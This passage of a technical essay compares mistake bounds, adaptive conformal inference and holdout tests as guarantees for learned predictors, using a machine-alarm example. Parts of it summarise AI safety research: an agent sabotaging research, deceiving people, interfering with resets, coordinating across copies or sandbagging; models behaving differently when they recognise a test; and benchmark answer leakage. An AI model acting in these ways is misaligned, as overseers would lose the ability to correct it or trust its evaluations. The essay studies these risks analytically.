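The bounds are much larger if the learner doesn't know the distribution. For this case, Blanchard and colleagues give a learner that makes on the order of T^α mistakes, with expected ordinary abstentions on the order of dT^(1−α). This holds for any 0 ≤ α < 1, provided the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. They also prove that no learner can do better on some classes. For a band, choosing α to make the two bounds equal gives roughly 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 ordinary abstentions in a year, ignoring constant factors.

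The learner is never told which inputs the adversary inserted. An operator who sees a long run of abstentions can't tell from the records whether the alarm is abstaining on the adversary's inputs or failing on ordinary readings.

### Limits on the long-run share of errors

Most deployed predictors are neural networks with no useful mistake bound. A vendor may instead offer a guarantee that doesn't require any rule to be right. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), puts a margin for error around each prediction. It widens the margin after a miss and narrows it after a success. The long-run share of misses then approaches a chosen target, whatever the data.

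Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this method to decide when a simulated car should stop following its usual controller. A neural network scores the safety of each proposed action. If the score doesn't clear a threshold that includes the margin, a learned backup controller takes over. At the next step, the filter checks whether the score was too optimistic by more than the margin, and counts an error if it was. The margin depends on a level αₜ, which the filter updates by

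αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target share of errors, λ is the learning rate, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A higher level means a smaller margin. With the settings in the car experiment, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, and a starting level of 0.2, the theorem allows at most 0.2T + 17 errors in T steps, or 217 in the first 1,000.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, because it doesn't prevent any particular violation. It also counts errors against the network's own later estimate of safety, so it isn't a limit on collisions, and it doesn't certify the backup controller.

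Like a mistake bound, a limit on the share of errors does not determine when they happen. An upper limit of 20% permits 1,000 steps without an error followed by 250 errors in a row. The filter even reduces its margin during a run without errors, because each such step raises the level by 0.01. After 81 of these steps, the level has risen from 0.2 to above 1, and the filter sets its margin to zero and uses the network's scores unadjusted. The total number of permitted errors also keeps growing. An alarm with a 1% limit could make about 5,256 errors every year, whereas a mistake bound of 18 limits the total across all years to 18.

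In tests, the adaptive filter did much better than its guarantee. In a driving task with obstacles, the usual controller spent an average of 287 of 1,000 steps in states that the network scored as unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the adaptive filter with a 20% target reduced it to 36. But the usual controller reached 5.9 goals per run, while the two filters reached only about 1.2 each.

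A guarantee on the average can hold for a useless predictor. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, note that a method can meet its target exactly by predicting either every possible value or none. With a target error rate of 5%, it could allow every value 19 times and none the twentieth time, without looking at the data. Forcing the average to stay very close to the target can also make individual predictions less reliable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that, for i.i.d. data, this happens once the permitted deviation after T rounds shrinks faster than 1/√T. Chance alone causes deviations of about that size, so a stricter method has to keep overcorrecting.

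Some variants limit when misses can happen. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) describes a method that keeps the share of misses within the target at all times by abstaining when another miss would break the limit. With a 1% target, the first miss can't come before round 100 or the second before round 200. But unused allowance accumulates, so a cluster of misses can follow a long period without any. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) instead limits how close together misses can be. Under conditions that include a fixed learning rate and bounded errors, a method with a 5% target has at least 19 successes after every miss. For a machine that can survive one missed alarm but not two in a row, that spacing may matter more than a small total number of misses.

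## Working out how much harm the allowed mistakes can do

A mistake bound counts every mistake as one, whether it wastes ten minutes or wrecks the machine. If no single mistake can cost more than C, then

total harm ≤ M × C

If C is unbounded, the harm is unbounded too, even when M is 1. The code screener had a mistake bound of 1, and its one mistake was passing the dangerous code.

### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

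Suppose a false alarm costs $100 for a wasted inspection and a missed alarm costs $10,000 in damage. Eighteen false alarms would cost $1,800, and eighteen missed alarms would cost $180,000.

The higher figure is possible. Suppose the halving algorithm stays silent on ties, and the adversary starts with reading 496. Of the 523,777 rules, 261,888 predict "alarm" and 261,889 predict "no alarm", so the learner stays silent and the adversary labels the reading "alarm". The adversary can keep doing this, choosing readings on which half or slightly fewer of the surviving rules predict "alarm", until the learner has missed 18 alarms.

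A learner can lower the cost by sounding the alarm more readily. Suppose it does so whenever at least one in 30 of the surviving rules predicts "alarm". Each false alarm then removes at least 1/30 of the rules, and each missed alarm leaves fewer than 1/30 of them. The true rule always survives, so after F false alarms and S missed ones

523,777 × (29/30)^F × (1/30)^S ≥ 1

This allows at most three missed alarms, and the most expensive combination costs $38,800.

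| When the learner sounds the alarm | Most mistakes | Most missed alarms | Highest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the rules predict it | 18 | 18 | $180,000 |
| At least one rule in 30 predicts it | 388 | 3 | $38,800 |
| Any rule predicts it | 1,023 | 0 | $102,300 |

The learner with the smallest mistake bound has the highest worst-case cost of the three. Halving is best if both kinds of mistake cost the same, but if a missed alarm costs $1 million, the learner that never misses one is best. A vendor who chose a learner for its low mistake count may therefore have chosen the wrong one.

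### When one mistake can be a disaster

Now suppose each mistake independently has a 1% chance of destroying the machine. The chance that the machine survives 18 mistakes is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%. To raise that chance to 99%, the engineers would have to cut the risk per mistake to about 0.056%. If the mistake bound were 1,000 and the risk per mistake stayed at 1%, the chance of surviving all 1,000 mistakes would be about 1 in 23,000.

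Mistakes may not be independent, but if each one still has a 1% chance of disaster, dependence can only slightly lower the chance of avoiding disaster. That chance is 82% if two disasters never occur in the same run, and 99% if either all 18 mistakes are disastrous or none is. Every other pattern gives a chance between these two.

A more serious problem is that the 1% figure may be wrong for the mistakes that occur in practice. Suppose a backup cooling system makes missed alarms harmless except during the 1% of the time it is down. Engineers who simulate missed alarms at random times will measure a 1% risk. But if the backup fails in hot weather, and hot weather also produces readings the alarm hasn't seen before, the mistakes will cluster when the backup is down. All 18 mistakes could then be disastrous. Someone who knows the maintenance schedule could also deliberately cause mistakes while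 the backup is down.

### When a count is enough

*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation *low-stakes* if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before its operators can correct it.

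The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that one output can make to the expected value of everything that follows, assuming that the system behaves as intended from then on. The second, k, is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of one that always behaves as intended by no more than the order of

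ρ × k × √T

Because ρ includes later consequences, a decision that disables the retraining process has a very large ρ, even if nothing visible happens that day.

If a missed alarm costs $10,000 and labels arrive immediately, this comes to about $7.3 million over a year of readings, or $14 per reading, before any constant factor. The mistake bound gives a much lower limit of $180,000, which doesn't grow with time. But an alarm that is low-stakes with prompt inspections can become high-stakes with slow ones. If labels arrive a day late, the halving bound is 25,938 mistakes, which could cost $259 million at $10,000 each.

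Christiano wants to divide a hard problem into parts. In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to anticipate every unusual input. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious. Developers can then concentrate on finding a good training objective.

He acknowledges two gaps in the mathematics. The usual proof of a √T limit needs a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. He expects a similar limit to hold relative to the best model that training can find, but would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. Also, nobody can calculate the exact value of each decision, because some consequences take years to appear.

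Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world in which every big change happens over thousands of days, in small steps that people don't understand. No single decision does much damage, but things still go badly wrong. A finite mistake bound would rule this out only if someone recognised each harmful step as a mistake and reported it.

A reader's review below the essay adds that leaving out robustness may be a problem for anyone who thinks it is the harder part. The reviewer also argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes case, and that many AI risk scenarios now involve abrupt, irreversible change. If that is right, most of the remaining danger is in high-stakes cases, where a count of mistakes is least informative.

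### A safety case that tolerates some errors

In a *safety case*, developers argue step by step, with evidence for each claim, that their system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

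They train the agent through *debate*, in which one AI system argues for an answer, another challenges it, and a human or simulated human judges the result. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share below a limit ε while the agent is in use.
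4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The third claim depends on judging every action by debate and retraining the agent every k steps. For the fourth, the developers estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. The developers then have to show that the agent is unlikely to make Z errors in one run.

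The sketch contains no figures, but suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 10 on average. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions and errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs will have at least 20. With two runs a day, that is two or three runs a year. The argument depends on the reset between runs, because if the agent could combine errors from two runs, each pair would have about a 53% chance of reaching 20.

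An error rate is also weaker than a mistake bound. Buhl and colleagues give a version of their guarantee in which total harm is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ε′ is the error rate left after training. The second term grows in proportion to time, so there is no lifetime limit on harm.

Buhl and colleagues list several ways the fourth claim could fail. Continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The agent may mislead people over a long period with technically true statements. It may interfere with the reset, or copies of it may coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. The first claim also has a large gap, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

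*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases because they tend to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because the agent's training continues during use. But an estimate of Z made before deployment could go out of date as the agent improves, so the developers would have to keep revising it.

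If a single error can do irreversible harm, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third also fails, because retraining after an error comes too late.

### Learning when mistakes are irreversible

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners for which one mistake may be one too many. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who supplies an action before any harm is done. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the learner takes action y on input x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs:

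μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, both calculated on the same inputs. If the mentor is always safe and the learner makes 18 mistakes, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, the regret is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

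The learner needs some way to tell when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some number L and any two inputs x and x′

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Even with this assumption, the problem can't be solved in general. If the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question goes to zero, then in the worst case its expected regret approaches 1, and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

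The proof divides a scale from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds with random inputs, and the learner can ask 1,000 questions. If L is 1, a wrong action never carries a risk above 0.005%. But at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, with an average risk of 0.0025% each. Its chance of survival is about one in 77,000. Capping the harm from each mistake doesn't protect the learner here because the number of mistakes isn't capped.

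The proof needs mentors whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. If the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that maps inputs to actions, belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the learner can succeed. The algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and draws its proposed action from them in proportion to weight. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed. This is a version of a standard method called Hedge.
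2. Before taking the proposed action, it checks whether the mentor has already recommended that action for a sufficiently similar input. If not, it asks.

The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the cost of each. For a longer run, the designer sets a stricter standard of similarity. The number of mistakes then grows slowly, but the cost of each falls faster, so the total goes to zero. If inputs have n dimensions, the regret is at most of the order of

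d × L × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

where d is the Littlestone dimension. The table shows the growth rates with L and d set to 1. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which would make the figures worse.

| Dimensions | Rounds | Mistakes | Highest risk per mistake | Total regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 3% |
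| 10 | 1 million | 2 | 27% | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 3 | 14% | 0.37 | 61% |

The results are encouraging in one dimension. In ten, the learner asks for help most of the time and the guarantee is still very weak, because covering a ten-dimensional space takes far more examples. Images and text have many more dimensions than ten.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so low regret doesn't rule out a catastrophe if the mentor would eventually cause one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no reliably safe mentor exists.

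### Multiplying the count by the cost

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turn the method into a more general recipe. Take any suitable learner with a limit R on its expected number of mistakes, and make it ask whenever its proposed action has no precedent within a distance ε. The added risk of catastrophe, summed over all rounds, is then at most

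L × ε × R

This is the M × C formula again, but now the learner controls C.

Suppose engineers inspect a random one in 20 of the alarm's readings, which limits it to 360 mistakes on average, and local generalisation holds with L equal to 0.01% per step. If the true band is 600 to 640, missing a reading at the edge adds at most a 0.01% risk of disaster, and missing one in the centre, 21 steps from the nearest safe reading, adds at most 0.21%. Missing 360 readings in the centre could therefore add a risk of up to 76%. If the alarm instead calls an engineer before acting, unless an engineer has already given the same answer for that reading or an adjacent one, each mistake adds at most 0.01%, and the total is at most 3.6%. This takes fewer than 900 extra calls on average over the alarm's lifetime.

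All this depends on danger rising gradually from the edge of the band. If a reading of 599 is harmless and one of 600 can destroy the machine, L is enormous and the limit is useless. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, advice about one could be dangerously wrong for the other. They answer that a better measure of similarity would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need the full measure, as long as it can determine how far a new input is from earlier ones.

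That answer requires whoever builds the similarity measure to already know where the risk jumps. The theory also assumes that the learner calculates the distances perfectly. In practice, this would require detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which the 2025 paper calls a major open problem. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid all mistakes. The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general, even when no adversary fully controls the inputs.

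The follow-up also covers situations where the learner's actions affect what it faces next. It gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Trial and error can't help because the learner gets only one try. Many earlier guarantees measure a learner's performance only in the situations it ends up in, so a learner that has made a disastrous mistake can still score perfectly from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who started from the same place and may have ended up somewhere much better.

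Plaut and colleagues prove that if the reward is at most 1 per round, total regret over T rounds in n dimensions grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The bound on average loss per round therefore goes to zero, but slowly. After a million rounds, it is about 3% of the maximum reward with one dimension and 53% with ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

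### Asking when the likely models disagree

A learner doesn't need a measure of similarity if it has a list of possible mentors. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that starts with a prior probability for each model of its mentor and updates these probabilities as it watches the mentor act. At each step it considers only the most probable models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives 30% and 70%, the imitator takes the first action with probability 30%, takes the second with probability 40%, and asks for help with probability 30%.

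As the models come to agree, the chance that the imitator asks the person for help falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which are sufficiently unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. The proof doesn't need a limit on how bad those events are, so it could in principle cover harms that nobody can quantify.

The numbers are far from practical, however. Suppose there are only two actions, the true model starts with a probability of one half, and the designer accepts a 10% chance that the imitator at some point stops considering the true model. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem gives a meaningful limit only for events that would have a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰ if the person were acting.

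Cohen and colleagues got much better results in a small simulation. The imitator recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations didn't suit them. It chose among 531,441 models, about as many as the alarm has rules. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The method requires the true model to be on the list, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic. The designer must also decide how improbable a model can become before the imitator ignores it. To do that, the designer has to estimate the true model's prior probability, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on how. Plaut and colleagues avoided the Bayesian approach because the calculations become intractable in complex environments.

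### Limiting how far a system can stray

For a physical system, the harm from a mistake often depends on how far the system has moved from where it should be. Ho and colleagues, whose theorem limits the number of steps on which a controller fails its requirement, also limit this distance. They assume that if the controller's model is wrong by an amount e, one step takes the system from a distance s to a distance of at most

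a × e × s + b

where a measures how strongly model errors amplify the distance and b covers outside disturbances. If D is again the diameter of the original set of models and c the competitive ratio, the distance after t steps is at most

exp(acD) × (e⁻ᵗ × starting distance + 1.58 × b)

where e⁻ᵗ shrinks towards zero, so the starting point soon stops mattering. This limit holds at every step, including those on which the controller makes a mistake. The engineers don't need a controller that is known to be stable at the start.

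The exponential makes the limit very sensitive to uncertainty in acD. If disturbances are at most 1 metre per step, the long-run limit is about 86 metres when acD is 4 and about 4.7 kilometres when acD is 8. Such a limit caps the harm only if the system can survive everywhere inside it, so a limit of 86 metres doesn't make a cart safe on a 10-metre track.

Ho and colleagues tested their approach on a cart with a hanging pole. The controller had to swing the pole upright and balance it by moving the cart, without leaving a fixed stretch of track or exceeding a maximum acceleration. It received noisy measurements, could not reset, and was not given the exact masses, length or friction. They ran it on 900 settings of these quantities and compared it with an ideal controller that was given the exact values.

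| Time limit | Swing-ups completed, ideal controller | Swing-ups completed, learning controller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 6 seconds | 40% | 20% |
| 12 seconds | 99% | 80% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 95% |
| 50 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The learning controller succeeded in all 900 settings, though in about 45 of them it took more than 30 seconds. These figures measure speed, not how far the cart strayed, so they don't show how tight the theoretical limit is. Ho and colleagues added a separate safety constraint to the controller to keep the cart on its track, using a standard technique called a control barrier function. An assessor who needs a cap on the severity of mistakes can look for a similar component, which engineers can test separately from the learner.

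## Weighing a mistake bound against a holdout test

A vendor who offers a mistake bound could usually run a holdout test as well, and for most AI products only the test is available. The test takes few resources and works on any predictor, and its mathematics fits in a few lines. But its conditions are hard to meet, especially for large AI models.

### 299 examples without an error

The engineers freeze the model, draw fresh labelled examples from the same source as the inputs it will meet in use, and count the errors. If the model's true error rate is p and the examples are i.i.d., it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above 1%, that is less than 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% once

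n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If a predictor makes no errors on 299 holdout examples, we can certify with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. For other error rates ε, the test needs about 3/ε examples without an error, because ln 20 is about 3.

The 95% describes the test, not the model. A model with an error rate above 1% has less than one chance in 20 of passing. If every model a vendor submits has an error rate just over 1%, about one in 20 will pass, and all of those certificates will be false.

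A test can also allow some errors. If the model makes e errors on n examples, the upper limit on its error rate, with confidence 1 − δ, is the largest p for which

C(n, 0)(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, e)pᵉ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵉ ≥ δ

The left side is the chance that a model with error rate p makes e errors or fewer. A longer test that tolerates an error or two is kinder to good models:

| Errors allowed | Examples needed to certify 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
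|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The engineers have to choose the number of examples and the number of errors allowed before they start. Suppose they pass a model that makes no errors on 299 examples, but if it makes one, they extend the test to 473 and pass it if it makes no more. A model with a 1% error rate then has a 7.6% chance of passing overall.

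A simpler formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. As Hsu (2017), in *Batch learning via online prediction*, states it, with probability at least 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This upper limit is easy to calculate but wastes data when errors are rare. It is 7.1% after 299 examples without an error, and reaching 1% takes almost 15,000 error-free examples. An assessor who sees a small error rate certified this way can often get a much lower limit from the same data by using the binomial formula.

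### What the test needs and what it doesn't

Nobody has to know the hypothesis class, and no rule has to be always right. The test treats the model as a sealed box, so 299 examples are enough for the alarm and also for a neural network with 8 billion parameters, where counting the settings gave a useless mistake bound. Once the test is over, it needs no more labels. It does have four conditions:

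1. The model stays frozen. After an update it is a different model, and the result no longer applies.
2. The model is independent of the test examples. Nobody trained it on them, or picked it because it did well on them.
3. The labels are right.
4. Inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test examples.

Because of the second condition, a test set can be used only once. Suppose a vendor trains 20 models with error rates just over 1%, tests them all on the same 299 examples and ships one that passes. If the models make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The vendor can bring the chance that any of the 20 passes back below 5% by using 597 examples. Testing each model on fresh examples doesn't remove the problem, because each model still has a chance to pass by luck. The assessor should therefore ask how many models failed before this one passed.

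The correction works only if the vendor chooses the 20 models before seeing any results. A vendor who sees which examples a model got wrong can fix exactly those errors, which makes a second test on the same set almost worthless.

### When the answers leak

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies widely used to measure progress in coding. Each problem comes from a bug report in a public Python project. The model sees the report and the code, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

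OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the description, so many correct solutions failed. In another fifth or so, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. These faults are equivalent to wrong labels in a holdout test.

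The audit covered only problems that models often fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 problems are still 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further progress.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

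Faulty tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommends a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder cases of leakage, and it is investing in privately written problems. For a deployed predictor, a more direct precaution is to collect the test examples after the vendor has frozen the model.

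### When the model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well in one and badly in the other. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic acknowledges that its models' awareness of being tested affects its confidence in their safety.

In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

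These audits looked for bad conduct, not wrong labels, but a holdout test has the same weakness. Adding examples doesn't help, because 300,000 test examples still measure only how the model behaves in tests. The engineers can instead label a random sample of the model's predictions in real use, so that there is no separate test for it to recognise. However, they would find errors only after they had happened.

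A mistake bound doesn't have this problem, since it applies to mistakes made in use, but nobody has a useful bound for a model like Mythos 5.2.

### One success or many in a row

A system with a low error rate per prediction can still fail regularly at jobs that take many predictions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on related prompts. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

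Some drop in the success rate is unavoidable when a job needs several correct predictions in a row. A model that is right on 97% of independent tries gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time, and a predictor with a 1% error rate gets through 100 independent predictions without an error only 37% of the time. An assessor who needs whole jobs to succeed should therefore test whole jobs. If 299 jobs all finish without a failure, the certificate bounds the share of jobs that fail.

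If the 299 examples consist of about 75 groups of four related prompts, a model that handles one prompt in a group will probably handle the others, so the test gives less information than 299 independent examples would. The formula treats the examples as independent, so it overstates the confidence.

The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* also don't estimate an error rate in use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the same model could have a much higher error rate if a customer starts sending more images and less text.

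### When the inputs change

Researchers call a change like this a *distribution shift*. The alarm the engineers froze earlier is wrong on the 60 steps from 641 to 700. Suppose only one reading in 1,000 falls in that range when the engineers run the test. The alarm's error rate is then 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of passing with no errors, and the certificate is true. A year later the machine settles at 680, where the alarm is wrong every time.

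In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured such a loss of accuracy. They trained neural networks to recognise tumour tissue in images of lymph nodes from three hospitals. The networks were right about 93% of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only about 70% of the time on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. A holdout test at the original hospitals would have overestimated accuracy at the new one by about 23 percentage points.

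A mistake bound helps most against this risk, because it holds no matter how the mix of readings changes, as long as its conditions are met.

Engineers can look for some shifts without labels by comparing the readings in use with the readings in the test. In the example above, they would see that readings near 680 have gone from rare to constant. But if the dangerous band itself moves, the readings may look the same, and engineers will need new labels to detect the change.

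### Turning a mistake bound into a guarantee for a frozen model

If the inputs are i.i.d. and realizable, a vendor can use a mistake bound to produce a frozen model with a guarantee. A *version* is any model the learner holds during training.

**Ship a random version.** The simplest method, which Hsu credits to Helmbold and Warmuth, is to run the learner on n labelled examples, keep all n + 1 versions (counting the one it started with), and ship one at random. Version t has seen only the first t − 1 examples. Example t is therefore as new to it as any future input, and it is equally likely to get either one wrong. Averaging over the versions gives

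expected error rate = expected number of mistakes on n + 1 examples / (n + 1) ≤ M / (n + 1)

For the alarm, M is 18, so about 1,800 examples bring the expected error rate down to 1%.

The vendor picks a version at random because a mistake bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A learner could get all 1,800 examples right and still end up with a bad version without exceeding its bound. The vendor can instead take a majority vote of all the versions on each input. Hsu notes that the majority's error rate is at most twice that of the randomly chosen version, or 2% here.

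The 1% is also only an average, so one unlucky run could produce a much worse model. It directly implies only that the chance of an error rate of 20% or more is at most 5%. By the same reasoning, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would require an average of 0.05%, which takes 36,000 examples.

**Wait for a long run without an error.** Chan (2021), in *Online to PAC conversion*, proves a guarantee with a stated confidence. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.) The learner updates only after mistakes, and the vendor ships the first version that gets

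k = (1/ε) × ln(M/δ)

examples right in a row. For the alarm, with ε at 1% and δ at 5%, k is 589. A version with an error rate above 1% survives that long with probability at most 1 in 360. There are at most 19 versions, and the nineteenth can't be bad, because the learner has no mistakes left to make. That leaves 18 chances for a bad version to slip through, with a total probability of at most 18/360, or 5%. The run has to be 589 examples instead of 299 because of those 18 chances.

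If each of the 19 versions used up a full run, the vendor would need about 11,200 examples. This figure is pessimistic because bad versions fail quickly. If the first 18 had error rates of 5%, each would last about 20 examples on average, and the whole process would take about 950. Gretta and Price prove in *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning* that the method needs only on the order of M/ε examples, unless the required confidence is extremely high. It needs to store only one version and a counter.

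**Add a holdout test.** Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, collects the versions first and then compares them on fresh examples, keeping the one that does best. According to Gretta and Price, the total number of examples is on the order of

(M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

which is about 2,100 for the alarm before any constant factor. The mistake bound helps here by keeping the list of candidates short. With at most 19 versions to compare, the correction for using one test set on all of them is small.

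| Method | Labelled examples for the alarm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ship a random version | about 1,800 | error rate of at most 1% on average |
| Wait for 589 correct in a row | at most about 11,200 | at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Collect versions, then test them | on the order of 2,100 | at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Test a model that already exists | 299, plus any used in training | at most 1%, with 95% confidence, if it passes |

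For an assessor with a finished model, the holdout test in the last row is the best choice. It needs the fewest new labels and no hypothesis class, and it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The other methods guarantee, before anyone collects data, that the process will end with a good model, which a test can't do because the model may fail it. A vendor can use that guarantee to plan how many labels to buy.

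A guarantee for i.i.d. inputs doesn't imply a finite mistake bound. Chan's example is a threshold on a continuous scale. An adversary can force mistakes on it forever, but about 300 i.i.d. examples are enough to learn it to within 1% error with 95% confidence. Suppose an alarm should sound above an unknown threshold. The learner can set its own threshold at the lowest dangerous reading it has seen, so that it errs only on dangerous readings below that one. Its error rate can exceed 1% only if none of the examples fell among the lowest dangerous readings that together make up 1% of all readings, and with 299 examples the chance of that is below 5%. So a vendor's lack of a finite mistake bound isn't evidence against a predictor whose inputs really are i.i.d.

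### Scoring each prediction before learning from it

A learner that receives labels in use produces test results as it goes, because it makes each prediction before it sees the answer. *Progressive validation*, which Blum, Kalai and Langford introduced, uses that record as a test. It divides the number of mistakes by the number of predictions, and for i.i.d. inputs Hsu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ

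error rate of a randomly chosen version ≤ mistakes / n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This is the Hoeffding formula again, except that all n examples count towards both training and testing. Suppose the engineers have 2,000 labelled examples. If they hold back half for a test, the margin at 95% confidence is 3.9 percentage points. With progressive validation, the margin is 2.7 points and the learner trains on nearly twice as many examples.

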